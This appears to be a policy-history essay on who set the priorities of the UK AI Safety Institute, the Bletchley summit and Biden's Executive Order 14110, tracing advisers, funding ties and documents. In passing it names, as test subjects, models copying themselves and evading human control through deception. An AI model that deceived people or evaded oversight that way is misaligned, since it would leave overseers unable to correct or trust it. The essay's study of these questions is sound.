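At London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak promised the taskforce's £100 million to safety research. The government announced Hogarth's appointment six days later. In September Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had taken the role 11 weeks earlier (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), which puts his start in late June.

By then the taskforce also had part of its method, which was early access to companies' models. TIME reported that the company heads had agreed at the May meeting to the access that Sunak announced in June. A team with early access to the most advanced models will tend to look for dangers in those models, and is badly placed to study a hiring program that a small firm has been running for years.

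| When | What the government planned | Who arrived or spoke up |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Taskforce appears in the defence and foreign policy strategy | |
| 13 April | | Hogarth publishes an essay on "God-like AI" |
| April, or in 2022 | | Nitarshan Rajkumar becomes an adviser in government |
| 24 April | £100m for infrastructure, public services and national capability | Matt Clifford advises until there is a chair |
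| 18 to 24 May | Sunak calls for "guardrails" and meets the company heads | |
| 12 June | £100m for safety research; companies promise early access | |
| 18 June | Safety research is "a key focus" | Hogarth becomes chair |
| 7 September | New name; focus on cyber and biological threats | Yarin Gal, David Krueger, Oliver Ilott and the first partners |
| October | 11 partners, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour | Jade Leung |
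| By May 2024 | | Geoffrey Irving |

Leung joined in October 2023, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and Irving was a research director by the time of that report in May 2024. Both may have greatly influenced the tests, but Hogarth had published the main subjects before either started work. Hogarth, Gal and Krueger joined too late to have caused the money to be redirected, at least as members of staff.

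Rajkumar has a better claim. He was an AI researcher who interrupted a PhD at Cambridge to advise Donelan, and Hogarth wrote that in June he was the only frontier AI researcher in the department. Hogarth also wrote that he had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Nitarshan Rajkumar* calls him a co-founder of the institute and a co-creator of the summit.

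The sources disagree about when Rajkumar started in government. Hogarth dated his arrival in the department to April 2023. When Rajkumar left in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years in the civil service, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reported that he had also advised the department's predecessor. That would put his start in 2022. Perhaps he advised the older department part-time and moved to the new one in April. On either date he was in government before Sunak moved the money, so the claim that he pushed for the change passes the hoop test. The earlier date makes the claim a little less likely, though, because he would have been advising for months when ministers published a plan about procurement and growth. He also worked on the government's supercomputing programme, so he cared about national capability as well as safety.

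Matt Clifford also helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to TIME. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which backs people starting technology firms, and chaired the government's agency for high-risk research. In March, Warnock (2023) reported Clifford's view that the government should have intervened in DeepMind. That concern about who owns the technology sounds a lot like the April announcement. If Clifford pushed for the turn to safety, his own emphasis probably shifted that spring as well.

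### The case for the recruits

Critics in 2023 focused on people who came later. In September Politico reported that effective altruist donors had funded three of the taskforce's four partner organisations and that the taskforce was recruiting through the movement's channels. It also reported that Clifford had urged people at an effective altruism conference to join the government. The government denied that effective altruists were steering its policy, but the denial is weak evidence because ministers would have been unlikely to admit it.

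The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, then looked into individuals. Paul Christiano, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board, had run a team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind ARC Evals. He had also been advising Open Philanthropy, the movement's main grantmaker, and sharing a house with its executive director when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Krueger, a Cambridge academic, had received five grants totalling $2.34 million from effective altruist funders. Byline Times, which published the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, wrote that he had "personally received" the money, but grants of that size usually pay for a research group rather than one researcher. DSIT did not answer The Citizens' questions.

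Krueger is the critics' best example because his job was to help the taskforce as it "scopes its research programme" before the summit. Someone the movement had funded for years was therefore advising on what the government should study. Even if nobody acted improperly, a researcher who thinks loss of control is the greatest danger will naturally suggest studying it.

The evidence on recruitment is weaker than it sounds. On the day of his appointment, Hogarth appealed on Twitter for AI specialists and safety researchers, saying he had £100 million to spend on AI safety. The same day, someone who said they had no connection with him or the taskforce copied the appeal to the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post called *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, and noted that Hogarth seemed to take extinction risks seriously. So forum readers learned of the jobs without any effort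 by the government. Clifford's conference appeal is better evidence, because there a government adviser sought these people out. But if officials were looking for people who already worried about catastrophe, they must have wanted the taskforce to share that concern before the recruits could argue for it.

The funding figure has a similar weakness. Because the movement's donors funded much of the safety community, almost any group that knew how to test for catastrophic risk had probably taken their money. The money also doesn't predict what a partner worked on. The four partners in the September report were ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety, the security company Trail of Bits and the Collective Intelligence Project. Trail of Bits is presumably the one without the funding, so the funded three would include the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders came to design tests of models'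 effects on society.

Rajkumar, Krueger and Yoshua Bengio also had academic ties to one another, which the critics didn't emphasise. Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded in Montreal. Krueger had studied there under Bengio, who joined the taskforce's advisory board. Krueger was also teaching at Cambridge while Rajkumar was a PhD student there. They could have found one another through ordinary academic contacts rather than through a movement.

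### Did the ideas arrive before the people?

Sunak may not have been first, because Hogarth's essay appeared in the Financial Times on 13 April, eleven days before the £100 million announcement and five weeks before Sunak called for guardrails. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth warned that God-like AI could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He asked companies to cooperate instead of racing, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. An Effective Altruism Forum member who shared the essay, in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, thought he had got a lot right. But Hogarth was an investor in AI companies, and The Citizens, which was searching for ties to effective altruism, did not report one for him.

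Given the order of events, Hogarth's essay may have persuaded Sunak, or Sunak may have picked Hogarth because they already agreed. Many people in Westminster read the Financial Times, and an investor of Hogarth's standing didn't need a government job to get his argument to a prime minister. Still, the essay was one of many warnings in those five weeks, and nothing in Sunak's remarks that May points to Hogarth in particular.

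It looks as if Sunak had decided on safety and then chose Hogarth to pursue it. If ministers had wanted a chair to run trials in hospitals, they would have had little reason to choose a man who had just published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The official notice gives some reason for doubt, because it praised Hogarth's commercial experience and contacts and didn't mention the essay. Perhaps ministers wanted a well-connected investor who could attract talent, and his fears were incidental.

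Hogarth was also in touch with the government before his name became public. By 18 June he had agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models, which probably took more than a couple of days to negotiate. He might have been advising the government while Sunak's staff drafted the speech of 12 June. The six-day gap between the speech and the appointment therefore shows only that Sunak went public first.

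The Center for AI Safety is a clearer example of an idea reaching government before the people who promoted it. Sunak reposted its sentence about extinction in May, when its staff had no official role. By September the centre was one of the taskforce's partners, and the taskforce had hired at least one researcher with experience there. The view that recruits set the priorities therefore fails if "recruits" means only people on the payroll. It is more plausible if the term includes people who were arguing in public and took up posts afterwards, although the sentence came too late to start Sunak's worry.

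### What the taskforce decided for itself

Sunak's instructions left the taskforce plenty of room to set its priorities. Hogarth told the Lords that his brief was to quickly build a research team that could help the government "get to grips with the appropriate guardrails for this technology". The June notice gave the chair and taskforce delegated authority to make decisions quickly. On 5 July Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, still treated the taskforce's priorities as an open question and offered suggestions in *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023). His company had already promised the taskforce access to its models.

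In the Lords, Baroness Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and asked whether the taskforce's work was confined to national security. Hogarth answered, "We have chosen to prioritise the national security risks up front". He called this sequencing and said the taskforce would build up its other work in parallel. He explained that people inside the "frontier community" had begun to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that waiting could be harmful. "We" might include ministers, but Hogarth gave the reasons as his own and traced the list of dangers to people in the field. His answer comes closer than anything else in the public record to showing that the recruits set the priorities, at least on the choice of subjects.

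The trials in public services stayed with DSIT and never became part of the institute's work. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who gave evidence beside Hogarth, had chaired a group for DSIT that collected ideas for the taskforce. The ideas included working closely with the call centres that deal with the public, and none concerned defence. The department was evidently still inviting proposals in line with the April plan, but the taskforce put its early effort elsewhere.

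Hogarth's choice of partners fits the same pattern. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, was not among the partners in September, although its chair, Doug Gurr, had welcomed the money in April. Jean Innes, its incoming chief executive, told the Lords that the short-term risks that most concerned her were mass disinformation, effects on jobs and sophisticated cyber-attacks. Of these, only cyber-attacks were also at the top of Hogarth's list.

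Hogarth's measure of progress also narrowed the field of recruits. He counted his researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three when he arrived to 50 in September and 150 by the end of October (Hogarth, 2023). Few places gave people that experience. The first team came from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations in or near the safety community: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Someone who had spent a decade studying biased benefit systems would have added nothing to the total. Hogarth may only have wanted people who could work on the newest models, but that preference would still bring in many who shared the safety community's worries.

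The recruits had less freedom over test methods. ARC Evals had already run its tests of self-copying on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, so the taskforce could adopt an existing technique. The companies also limited how it could test. TIME reported that after the June announcement the government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused. Officials found they could do most of what they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request. They also got the companies to agree not to keep logs of the tests. A small team in Downing Street was still working out what "early or priority access" meant after Sunak had announced it, which suggests he had settled the principle and left almost all the detail to others.

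### The security officials

The effective altruism account explains little about much of the early taskforce. Three of the seven people on its advisory board came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The Citizens' findings cover Christiano, Clifford, Bengio and Krueger, but not these three. The critics also accused the taskforce of dwelling on a "far-off apocalypse", but its September report began with cyber-attacks and biological threats, which intelligence agencies and the military had worried about long before chatbots.

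Career officials also ran much of the organisation. Oliver Ilott, its director, came straight from leading Sunak's domestic private office in Downing Street, and had earlier run a COVID strategy team. Nate Burnikell, the head of safety, had worked on COVID, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees, according to *Nate Burnikell*. Neither has an obvious link to the safety community. Because Ilott was a trusted former aide, Sunak had a good chance of hearing about it if Hogarth's researchers were taking the taskforce in a direction he didn't want.

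The recruits and the security officials would probably have agreed on biological and cyber threats, which makes it harder to credit the recruits with choosing them. The recruits probably had the most influence on the tests of self-copying and the work on "deceptive behaviour" that Hogarth's partners had taken on by the end of October, even though Sunak had been talking publicly about extreme risks since June. Researchers such as Christiano and Krueger worried about software that deceives its owner to pursue its own goals, while GCHQ had no particular tradition of doing so.

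Lawrence asked the Lords why the government wasn't doing the security work in the Ministry of Defence. He suspected much of it was already going on. If he was right, officials may have been briefing ministers about AI and weapons well before anyone hired Hogarth. Those officials were already in government, so comparing arrival dates with Sunak's change of mind can't show how much they influenced it.

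## Who set the Bletchley summit's agenda, and did the institute inherit it?

While Hogarth was hiring the taskforce's first researchers, Sunak's staff were planning the summit he had promised in June. Twenty-eight countries took part in it at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and published the institute's founding paper. In it DSIT defined the AI systems the institute would study and added that this definition "matches the scope" of the summit. If the summit's organisers chose to focus on catastrophic risk and the institute copied them, the prime minister's circle is more likely to have set the institute's priorities than the taskforce's researchers are.

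### Frontier AI was the subject by August

The UK government had narrowed the summit to frontier AI by 10 August 2023, when it appointed two people to lead the preparations. In a note to editors in the Foreign Office's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* (2023), it called the event the first global AI safety summit "focused on frontier systems in AI". A summit on "AI safety" could also have covered topics such as driverless cars or software that scores benefit claims.

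One of the two was Matt Clifford, the investor who had helped to design the taskforce. The other was Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave as a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Clifford told MPs on 8 November that both had been "hauled in from outside", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He also said he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier, which would be the end of August. That would be after frontier AI was chosen as the subject, but he may well have had a say in the choice, because he had been advising the government since the spring and ministers presumably discussed the job with him before they announced it.

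The taskforce's researchers have a much weaker claim to having set the agenda. Hogarth had been chair for less than two months by 10 August, and the government had not yet announced Yarin Gal or David Krueger. Among the recruits, that leaves Hogarth and Nitarshan Rajkumar, whom UKTN calls a leading figure behind the summit.

Most of the other known organisers were political staff or officials, such as de Zoete. Oliver Jones, who was private secretary to two prime ministers, also worked on the summit, according to the profile *Oliver Jones*. The work extended well beyond Downing Street. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that her part of government had spent "so much of the summer" on the summit. She was responding to a complaint that policy had swung from innovation to risk, and she could see where it came from.

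The focus on frontier AI left open which of its dangers to discuss, since the most capable models can give biased advice as well as help with weapons. Officials singled out two kinds of risk in the guidance that introduced the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). One was misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to act in line with their values and intentions.

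The officials left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to international bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, which already had work under way, and to Britain's regulators and the plans in the March white paper. They insisted that they weren't minimising these harms, only avoiding duplication. That argument is reasonable, but it also suited anyone who already cared more about the other two risks. The guidance doesn't show which motive came first.

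### Clifford's reasons

Clifford gave the committee the fullest account of why the organisers acted when they did. He said OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, and that training it was rumoured to have cost about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment generally produced more capable models, but nobody could predict what they would be able to do. By default, companies would make them available to a very broad range of people, some of whom might wish Britain harm. Clifford said Sunak had seen in the summer that this was "the calm before the storm".

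He then divided safety into two parts. The first covered what powerful systems can do, who has access to them and how to limit that access. The second covered whether a system's actions match its user's intentions. These parts are close to the guidance's two categories, misuse and loss of control.

Clifford's argument explains the hurry better than the choice of subject. If nobody can predict what a new model will do, nobody can predict how biased it will be either, and a government could have used the calm to prepare tests for bias. To focus on bioweapons, the organisers also had to decide that a rare, enormous harm should come before a common, smaller one. Sunak had made that case at the Royal Society. Clifford mostly took it for granted in front of the MPs, and when the chair, Greg Clark, asked him whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was.

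As the prime minister's representative, Clifford had an obvious reason to credit Sunak with the idea. But Sunak had already used at least part of the reasoning before Clifford took the job, when he talked about models' undiscovered abilities on 12 June. That doesn't show whether Clifford had suggested it to him as an adviser.

He had commercial reasons too. When asked, as he often was, why an entrepreneur would emphasise safety rather than innovation, he replied that people will adopt AI only if it is safe. Testing the largest models would also spare start-ups that build on models from OpenAI or Google from paying for their own safety checks, because the developers would already have done them. He praised the white paper for not burdening other companies.

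According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, some people at the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the summit, claimed that technology companies had driven the summit's narrow focus in order to control the debate about regulation. Clifford rejected the charge, pointing out that the big companies were the ones who had to open their models to testing. He also conceded that the agreement was not binding and that, in theory, the companies could "walk away from it tomorrow", so the burden on them seems fairly light. But light scrutiny doesn't show that the companies chose the subject, and Sunak had his own reasons for avoiding regulation.

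### How bias got onto the agenda

By the time the summit opened, bias and other present-day harms had a place in most of its documents.

| Text | Main emphasis | Bias and other present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Summit guidance, autumn 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Left to other international bodies and to domestic policy |
| Programme, 16 October | Misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control | A fourth roundtable, on elections, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality |
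| Discussion paper, October | Misuse and loss of control | Biased advice and deepfakes among the risks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Frontier AI, including catastrophic risks such as bioweapons | Societal harms, fairness and bias |
| Institute's founding paper, 2 November | Dual-use capabilities, system safety, loss of control | Societal impacts, including bias, privacy and discrimination |

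The government surveyed the dangers in its discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, which two law firms described differently. Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* identified misuse and loss of control as the government's two overarching concerns. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) said the government had cast the risks "quite widely", from a threat to human existence to deepfakes that make people distrust what they see. Both descriptions can be right, because a paper can cover many risks and still give priority to two.

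The larger change came in the programme, which the UK government published on 16 October. Three of its four roundtables on risk stayed close to the guidance. The fourth, on the integration of frontier AI into society, included several of the harms that the guidance had assigned to other forums. But the guidance still left bias and misinformation to existing processes when officials last updated it, on 31 October, so the fourth roundtable looks more like a concession to critics than a change of mind.

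Nobody has explained publicly who won the concession, but the dates make some candidates less likely. The government held four official events with outside bodies before the summit. Those with the Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy took place only four or five days before it published the programme, and those with techUK and the Royal Society took place afterwards. Officials could have added a roundtable in those few days, but they had probably been hearing the same complaint since early September, when Clifford and Black began talking to other governments and AI companies. Donelan also held a roundtable with civil society groups.

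At least one adviser from the safety community argued for a broader summit. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had worked mostly on extreme risks. TIME reported before the summit that she spent much of her time advising British officials on AI policy and had encouraged them to engage AI ethics experts. She told the magazine she was "almost worrying" that the attention to extreme risks had gone too far. She thought inequality, disinformation, threats to democracy and concentrated power weren't getting enough attention.

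After the summit, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience announced that she had been seconded to DSIT one day a week to advise on regulation, so that job can't have shaped the summit's scope. The think tank did contribute to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a government report published around the time of the summit that sets out nine practices for companies. It worked on the parts about reporting on models, sharing information and managing risk. So the safety community helped shape what the government asked of companies, while its best-placed adviser was asking for more attention to the harms that critics accused the community of ignoring.

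The taskforce did some of the work on those harms itself. Its researchers opened each roundtable with a presentation, and Clifford told the MPs that one of these was on bias and social harms. In the demonstration, researchers changed the cues about a user's social class, and the model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. He offered this as proof that the organisers hadn't excluded the subject. The demonstration is some evidence that the recruits had at least some interest in bias, though it doesn't amount to a research programme.

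None of this satisfied the critics. In the week before the summit, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted complaints about "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus", though his *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* still gave Sunak credit for trying to lead. Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official who gave evidence beside Clifford, thought the press had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about the present and those worried about extinction. He said the civil society groups on the guest list didn't fall into one camp.

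### What other governments changed

All 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. A draft circulating two weeks earlier gave developers of "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" frontier systems a particularly strong responsibility for safety, according to Fortune (2023). Britain was also proposing follow-up meetings every six months and an expert panel to report on the state of the science. Most of that survived in some form. South Korea agreed to host a summit six months later and France one after that, and Bengio, a member of the taskforce's advisory board, agreed to chair the report.

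Catastrophic risk also remained in the Declaration, which Clifford described as covering both terrorists who might use AI to build a bioweapon and the harm that widespread AI use might do to society. Mian said it recognised the need for fairness and for dealing with bias. In a statement as the summit's chair, the UK government wrote that countries would work towards "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe", wording broad enough to cover both biased and dangerous chatbots. Clifford admitted that the negotiators had to keep the text "relatively high-level" to include China.

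He refused to discuss the negotiations in detail, so most attempts to match a line in the Declaration to a particular government are guesswork. But he did name three subjects that remained unsettled:

- whether developers should release powerful models openly, for anyone to download and alter;
- how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects count as safety issues;
- what role poorer countries should have when a few companies in the United States, China and London build the largest models.

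In the Declaration, 28 governments agreed to put catastrophic risk on a list, and some of them evidently wanted other things on it too, so the Declaration doesn't show that they shared Sunak's priorities. In its summary as chair, the UK government credited Sunak's speech of 26 October with framing the discussion, but the speech can't have shaped the programme, which had come out ten days earlier.

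### From the summit to the institute

In the institute's founding paper, DSIT reused the summit guidance's definition of AI safety almost word for word. Officials had defined it in the guidance as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, to anyone from an individual to the whole world. DSIT added "understanding" the harms to the definition, and "social" harms to the list of physical, psychological and economic ones.

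The institute's four evaluation priorities also overlap with the four roundtables on risk. Misuse became dual-use capabilities, and integration into society became societal impacts. Loss of control was on both lists, and DSIT added a possible test of whether people could use AI systems to build more powerful ones. The subject of the fourth roundtable, unpredictable advances, became the institute's mission to "minimise surprise" rather than a set of tests. System safety and security was the only evaluation priority without its own roundtable.

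The discussions at Bletchley came too late to set the institute's four priorities. DSIT published the paper alongside the summit, so officials must have written most of it before the discussions ended. Sunak had announced the institute a week before the summit, and on 31 October the UK government was already telling the groups it had consulted which risks the institute would explore. If the summit influenced the institute, it did so through the months of preparation.

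During those months the two projects shared many people, including de Zoete and Rajkumar. In September ministers made Clifford vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board "to unite the taskforce's work with preparations for the summit", according to text reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Jones later became a deputy director responsible for international AI policy, and his profile lists him at the institute. The two projects also influenced each other. The taskforce was already writing about cyber-attacks and biological threats on 7 September, more than a month before the summit programme appeared, and its researchers supplied the evidence for the roundtables.

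It seems most likely that one fairly small group produced both agendas, although none of the documents names its drafters and overlapping jobs don't prove who wrote what. Even if the same people wrote both, that doesn't show whether leaders or recruits had the decisive voice, because the group included a political adviser, an investor, career officials and at least one AI researcher. The leaders have the better claim to the focus on frontier AI because of the date of the August announcement. It is less clear who chose the particular dangers, because misuse and loss of control appeared in the guidance only after Hogarth had been in post for months.

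The summit did leave the institute with one practical constraint. On the second day, Sunak met like-minded governments and nine AI companies, without China. The companies agreed to let governments test their next models before release, and Clifford said this access was for testing "extreme risks for national security". The promise extended an arrangement three of the companies had accepted in June. A tester who gets a few weeks with an unreleased model under such an agreement will probably spend them testing for weapons and hacking risks, since anyone can measure bias once the model is public.

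### What happened to "all the risks"?

Sunak's promise was broader than the companies'. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, repeated his statement at the Royal Society that the institute would explore "all the risks", including bias. Two days earlier, the government had told the groups it consulted much the same thing. The promise partly served to reassure people who thought the summit was too narrow.

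On paper, DSIT kept societal impacts as one of the four priorities. But it wrote only that the early tests would "likely" cover the four areas, and it gave no order or budget for them. The press release was more definite about the first task, which was preparing to test the powerful models expected in 2024 before their release.

Following the founding paper would also have led staff to put less effort into bias, whatever they personally thought was most important. The institute was to concentrate on research that universities and companies couldn't do or weren't doing. For societal impacts, it would build on existing work by bodies such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and it might run some of its societal-impact tests after a model's release. The paper listed no similar British bodies for loss of control.

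The plan depended on the other bodies doing their share, and Greg Clark doubted that they would. He reminded Mian that the government's standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year. Mian confirmed that the government had abolished the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, one of the bodies whose work the institute was supposed to build on. Clark asked whether the institute would instruct regulators on matters such as discrimination, as Vice-President Kamala Harris had said the new American institute would. Mian said it was probably too early to give a definitive answer. He thought existing regulators could deal with harms from everyday uses of AI, and that "the gap has been on the safety side".

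## Why did Biden's executive order direct testing at dual-use models?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that didn't need a vote in Congress. In it he singled out "dual-use foundation models", large AI systems that might help someone build a weapon or break into computers, and told agencies to prepare for testing them. The US AI Safety Institute spent much of 2024 working on the same models. The institute did not exist when Biden signed the order, so its staff could not have put the models in it. But some of the people who helped write the order had ties to the AI safety community, and the institute later hired a researcher whose organisation had pioneered one of the tests.

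### What made a model "dual-use"

Biden's definition, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), begins with how the model is built. A dual-use foundation model learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting missing pieces of the data instead of learning from labels people have written. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and people can apply it to many kinds of work. It must also perform well at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition includes three examples:

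- weapons: the model makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyber-attack: it enables powerful attacks on a wide range of targets by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evasion of human control: it can get around people's control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

These match the two categories British officials chose for the summit, misuse and loss of control. A model met the definition even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests, so testers had reason to find out what it could do once someone bypassed the refusals. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, later pointed out that AI researchers also use "foundation model" for smaller models, and that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities.

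Nobody can tell from the definition alone whether a half-trained model will turn out to be dangerous, so Biden's drafters used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could set better criteria. Companies had to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast connections between its machines. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 11.6 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes, though real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum and would take longer.

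The reports had to cover a company's training plans, how it protected its models from theft, and the results of its red-team tests. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The duty lasted until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Companies only had to report, and Biden gave no agency the power to stop them from releasing a model.

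### How much of the order was about something else?

Much of Biden's executive order covered subjects other than safety and security. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* calls the order the longest ever written, citing the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The part on safety and security takes up about eight pages of the Federal Register, and the four parts on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy together take up about eight more. Biden told the Labor Department to write guidance on discrimination by hiring software, the housing department to do the same for tenant screening, and the attorney general to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail and policing. He told the health department to deal with automated decisions about public benefits.

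Biden's choice of priorities for the whole government was therefore much broader than the institute's eventual agenda. The narrowing came from how he divided the work. Most of the tasks about bias went to departments that already enforced the relevant laws, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that would house the new institute, got most of its tasks from the safety part. It had 270 days to:

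- write companions for generative AI to two of its existing guides, on managing AI risk and on developing secure software;
- start producing guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, with a focus on harmful abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- write guidelines to help developers, especially developers of dual-use models, run red-team tests;
- help to make testing environments available.

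NIST also had work on labelling AI-generated content, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and privacy techniques. None of this required NIST to test a company's unreleased model. The Energy Department was supposed to build evaluation tools for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, and the companies would run their own red-team tests and report the results.

Biden's order didn't create an AI safety institute, although later accounts often say it did. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* traces the institute to the order, while Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) traces it to international discussions at the British summit. Vice-President Harris announced it in London on 1 November. According to the White House summary of her announcement, the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks for "dangerous capabilities", carry out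 evaluations itself, and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and watermarking. So the White House had added hands-on testing to NIST's job within two days of the order, before naming anyone to run the institute.

### What the companies had already promised

Some of the order's language came from voluntary commitments that the White House announced on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to red-team their models, paying particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of giving models tools, models' ability to copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias.

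Biden's order listed the tests companies had to report until NIST wrote its own guidance. They covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and "self-replication or propagation". These are almost the same subjects in the same sequence, but without societal risks. Perhaps the drafters thought the order's civil rights section dealt with bias, or didn't think bias belonged under a law about national defence. In either case, they could have left it out while still thinking it important.

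The item on self-replication is the most interesting, because few people outside the safety community were worrying about it in 2023. OpenAI had described ARC Evals' test for it when it released GPT-4 that March. Companies first used a test that safety researchers had devised, then promised the White House they would do such testing, and then the president required them to report it. The researchers didn't need government jobs for any of this to happen. White House staff may have thought of the risk independently, but the similarity of the lists makes that less likely.

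### The RAND dispute

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has worked for the American military since the 1940s, helped the White House with the order. People disagree about how much it helped and whether it matters that RAND had taken money from effective altruist donors.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, and Jeff Alstott, one of its senior scientists, had both worked on technology at the White House under Biden. A Politico report called them "well-known effective altruists", according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and called RAND's role in drafting the order "crucial". In *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), Open Philanthropy describes a further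 $2.5 million gift for Matheny to spend at his discretion and says it was impressed by his past work, including at the White House.

In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny demanding an explanation. He cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on the safety part in particular. He also claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. Alstott (2023) numbered his proposals in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, so the claim is easy to check.

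| Alstott's proposal in September 2023 | What Biden ordered in October |
|---|---|
| Require owners of large computing clusters to report them, secure them and identify customers doing very large training runs | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes rules on cloud companies' foreign customers |
| Require developers to protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Same threshold, but developers only report their protections |
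| Independent safety assessments at each stage, and the option of holding back unsafe models | Developers report their own red-team results; nobody can hold a model back |
| A safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | No equivalent in the safety part |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to know their customers | Standards that include customer screening, as a condition of federal research money |
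| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | The same standards, with no set length |

Cruz overstated the match. The order covered the subjects of five proposals, usually in a weaker form, and left out the strongest one, an independent check that could delay a model. If RAND wrote the first draft, someone in the White House weakened it.

Still, the resemblance is too close for RAND to have been marginal. Alstott's threshold of 10²⁶ operations appears unchanged in the order. Other people might have picked the same round number, since he described it as several times larger than for any system yet made, but he had also paired it with the reporting of clusters and the screening of synthetic DNA. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his April testimony to another Senate subcommittee, Matheny (2023) had already suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report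 large clusters, training runs and models. His threshold for training runs was 10²⁷ "bit operations". If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, that is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations, or roughly 60% of Biden's figure.

The two testimonies explain what the order says about weapons and reporting much better than they explain its third example, evasion of human control. Matheny didn't mention it in April. The closest Alstott came was including "progressively more general intelligence" in a list of things that AI might proliferate. The phrase "evasion of human control" may have been in RAND's private drafts, or the White House may have taken the idea from the companies or from the many researchers who were warning about it that summer.

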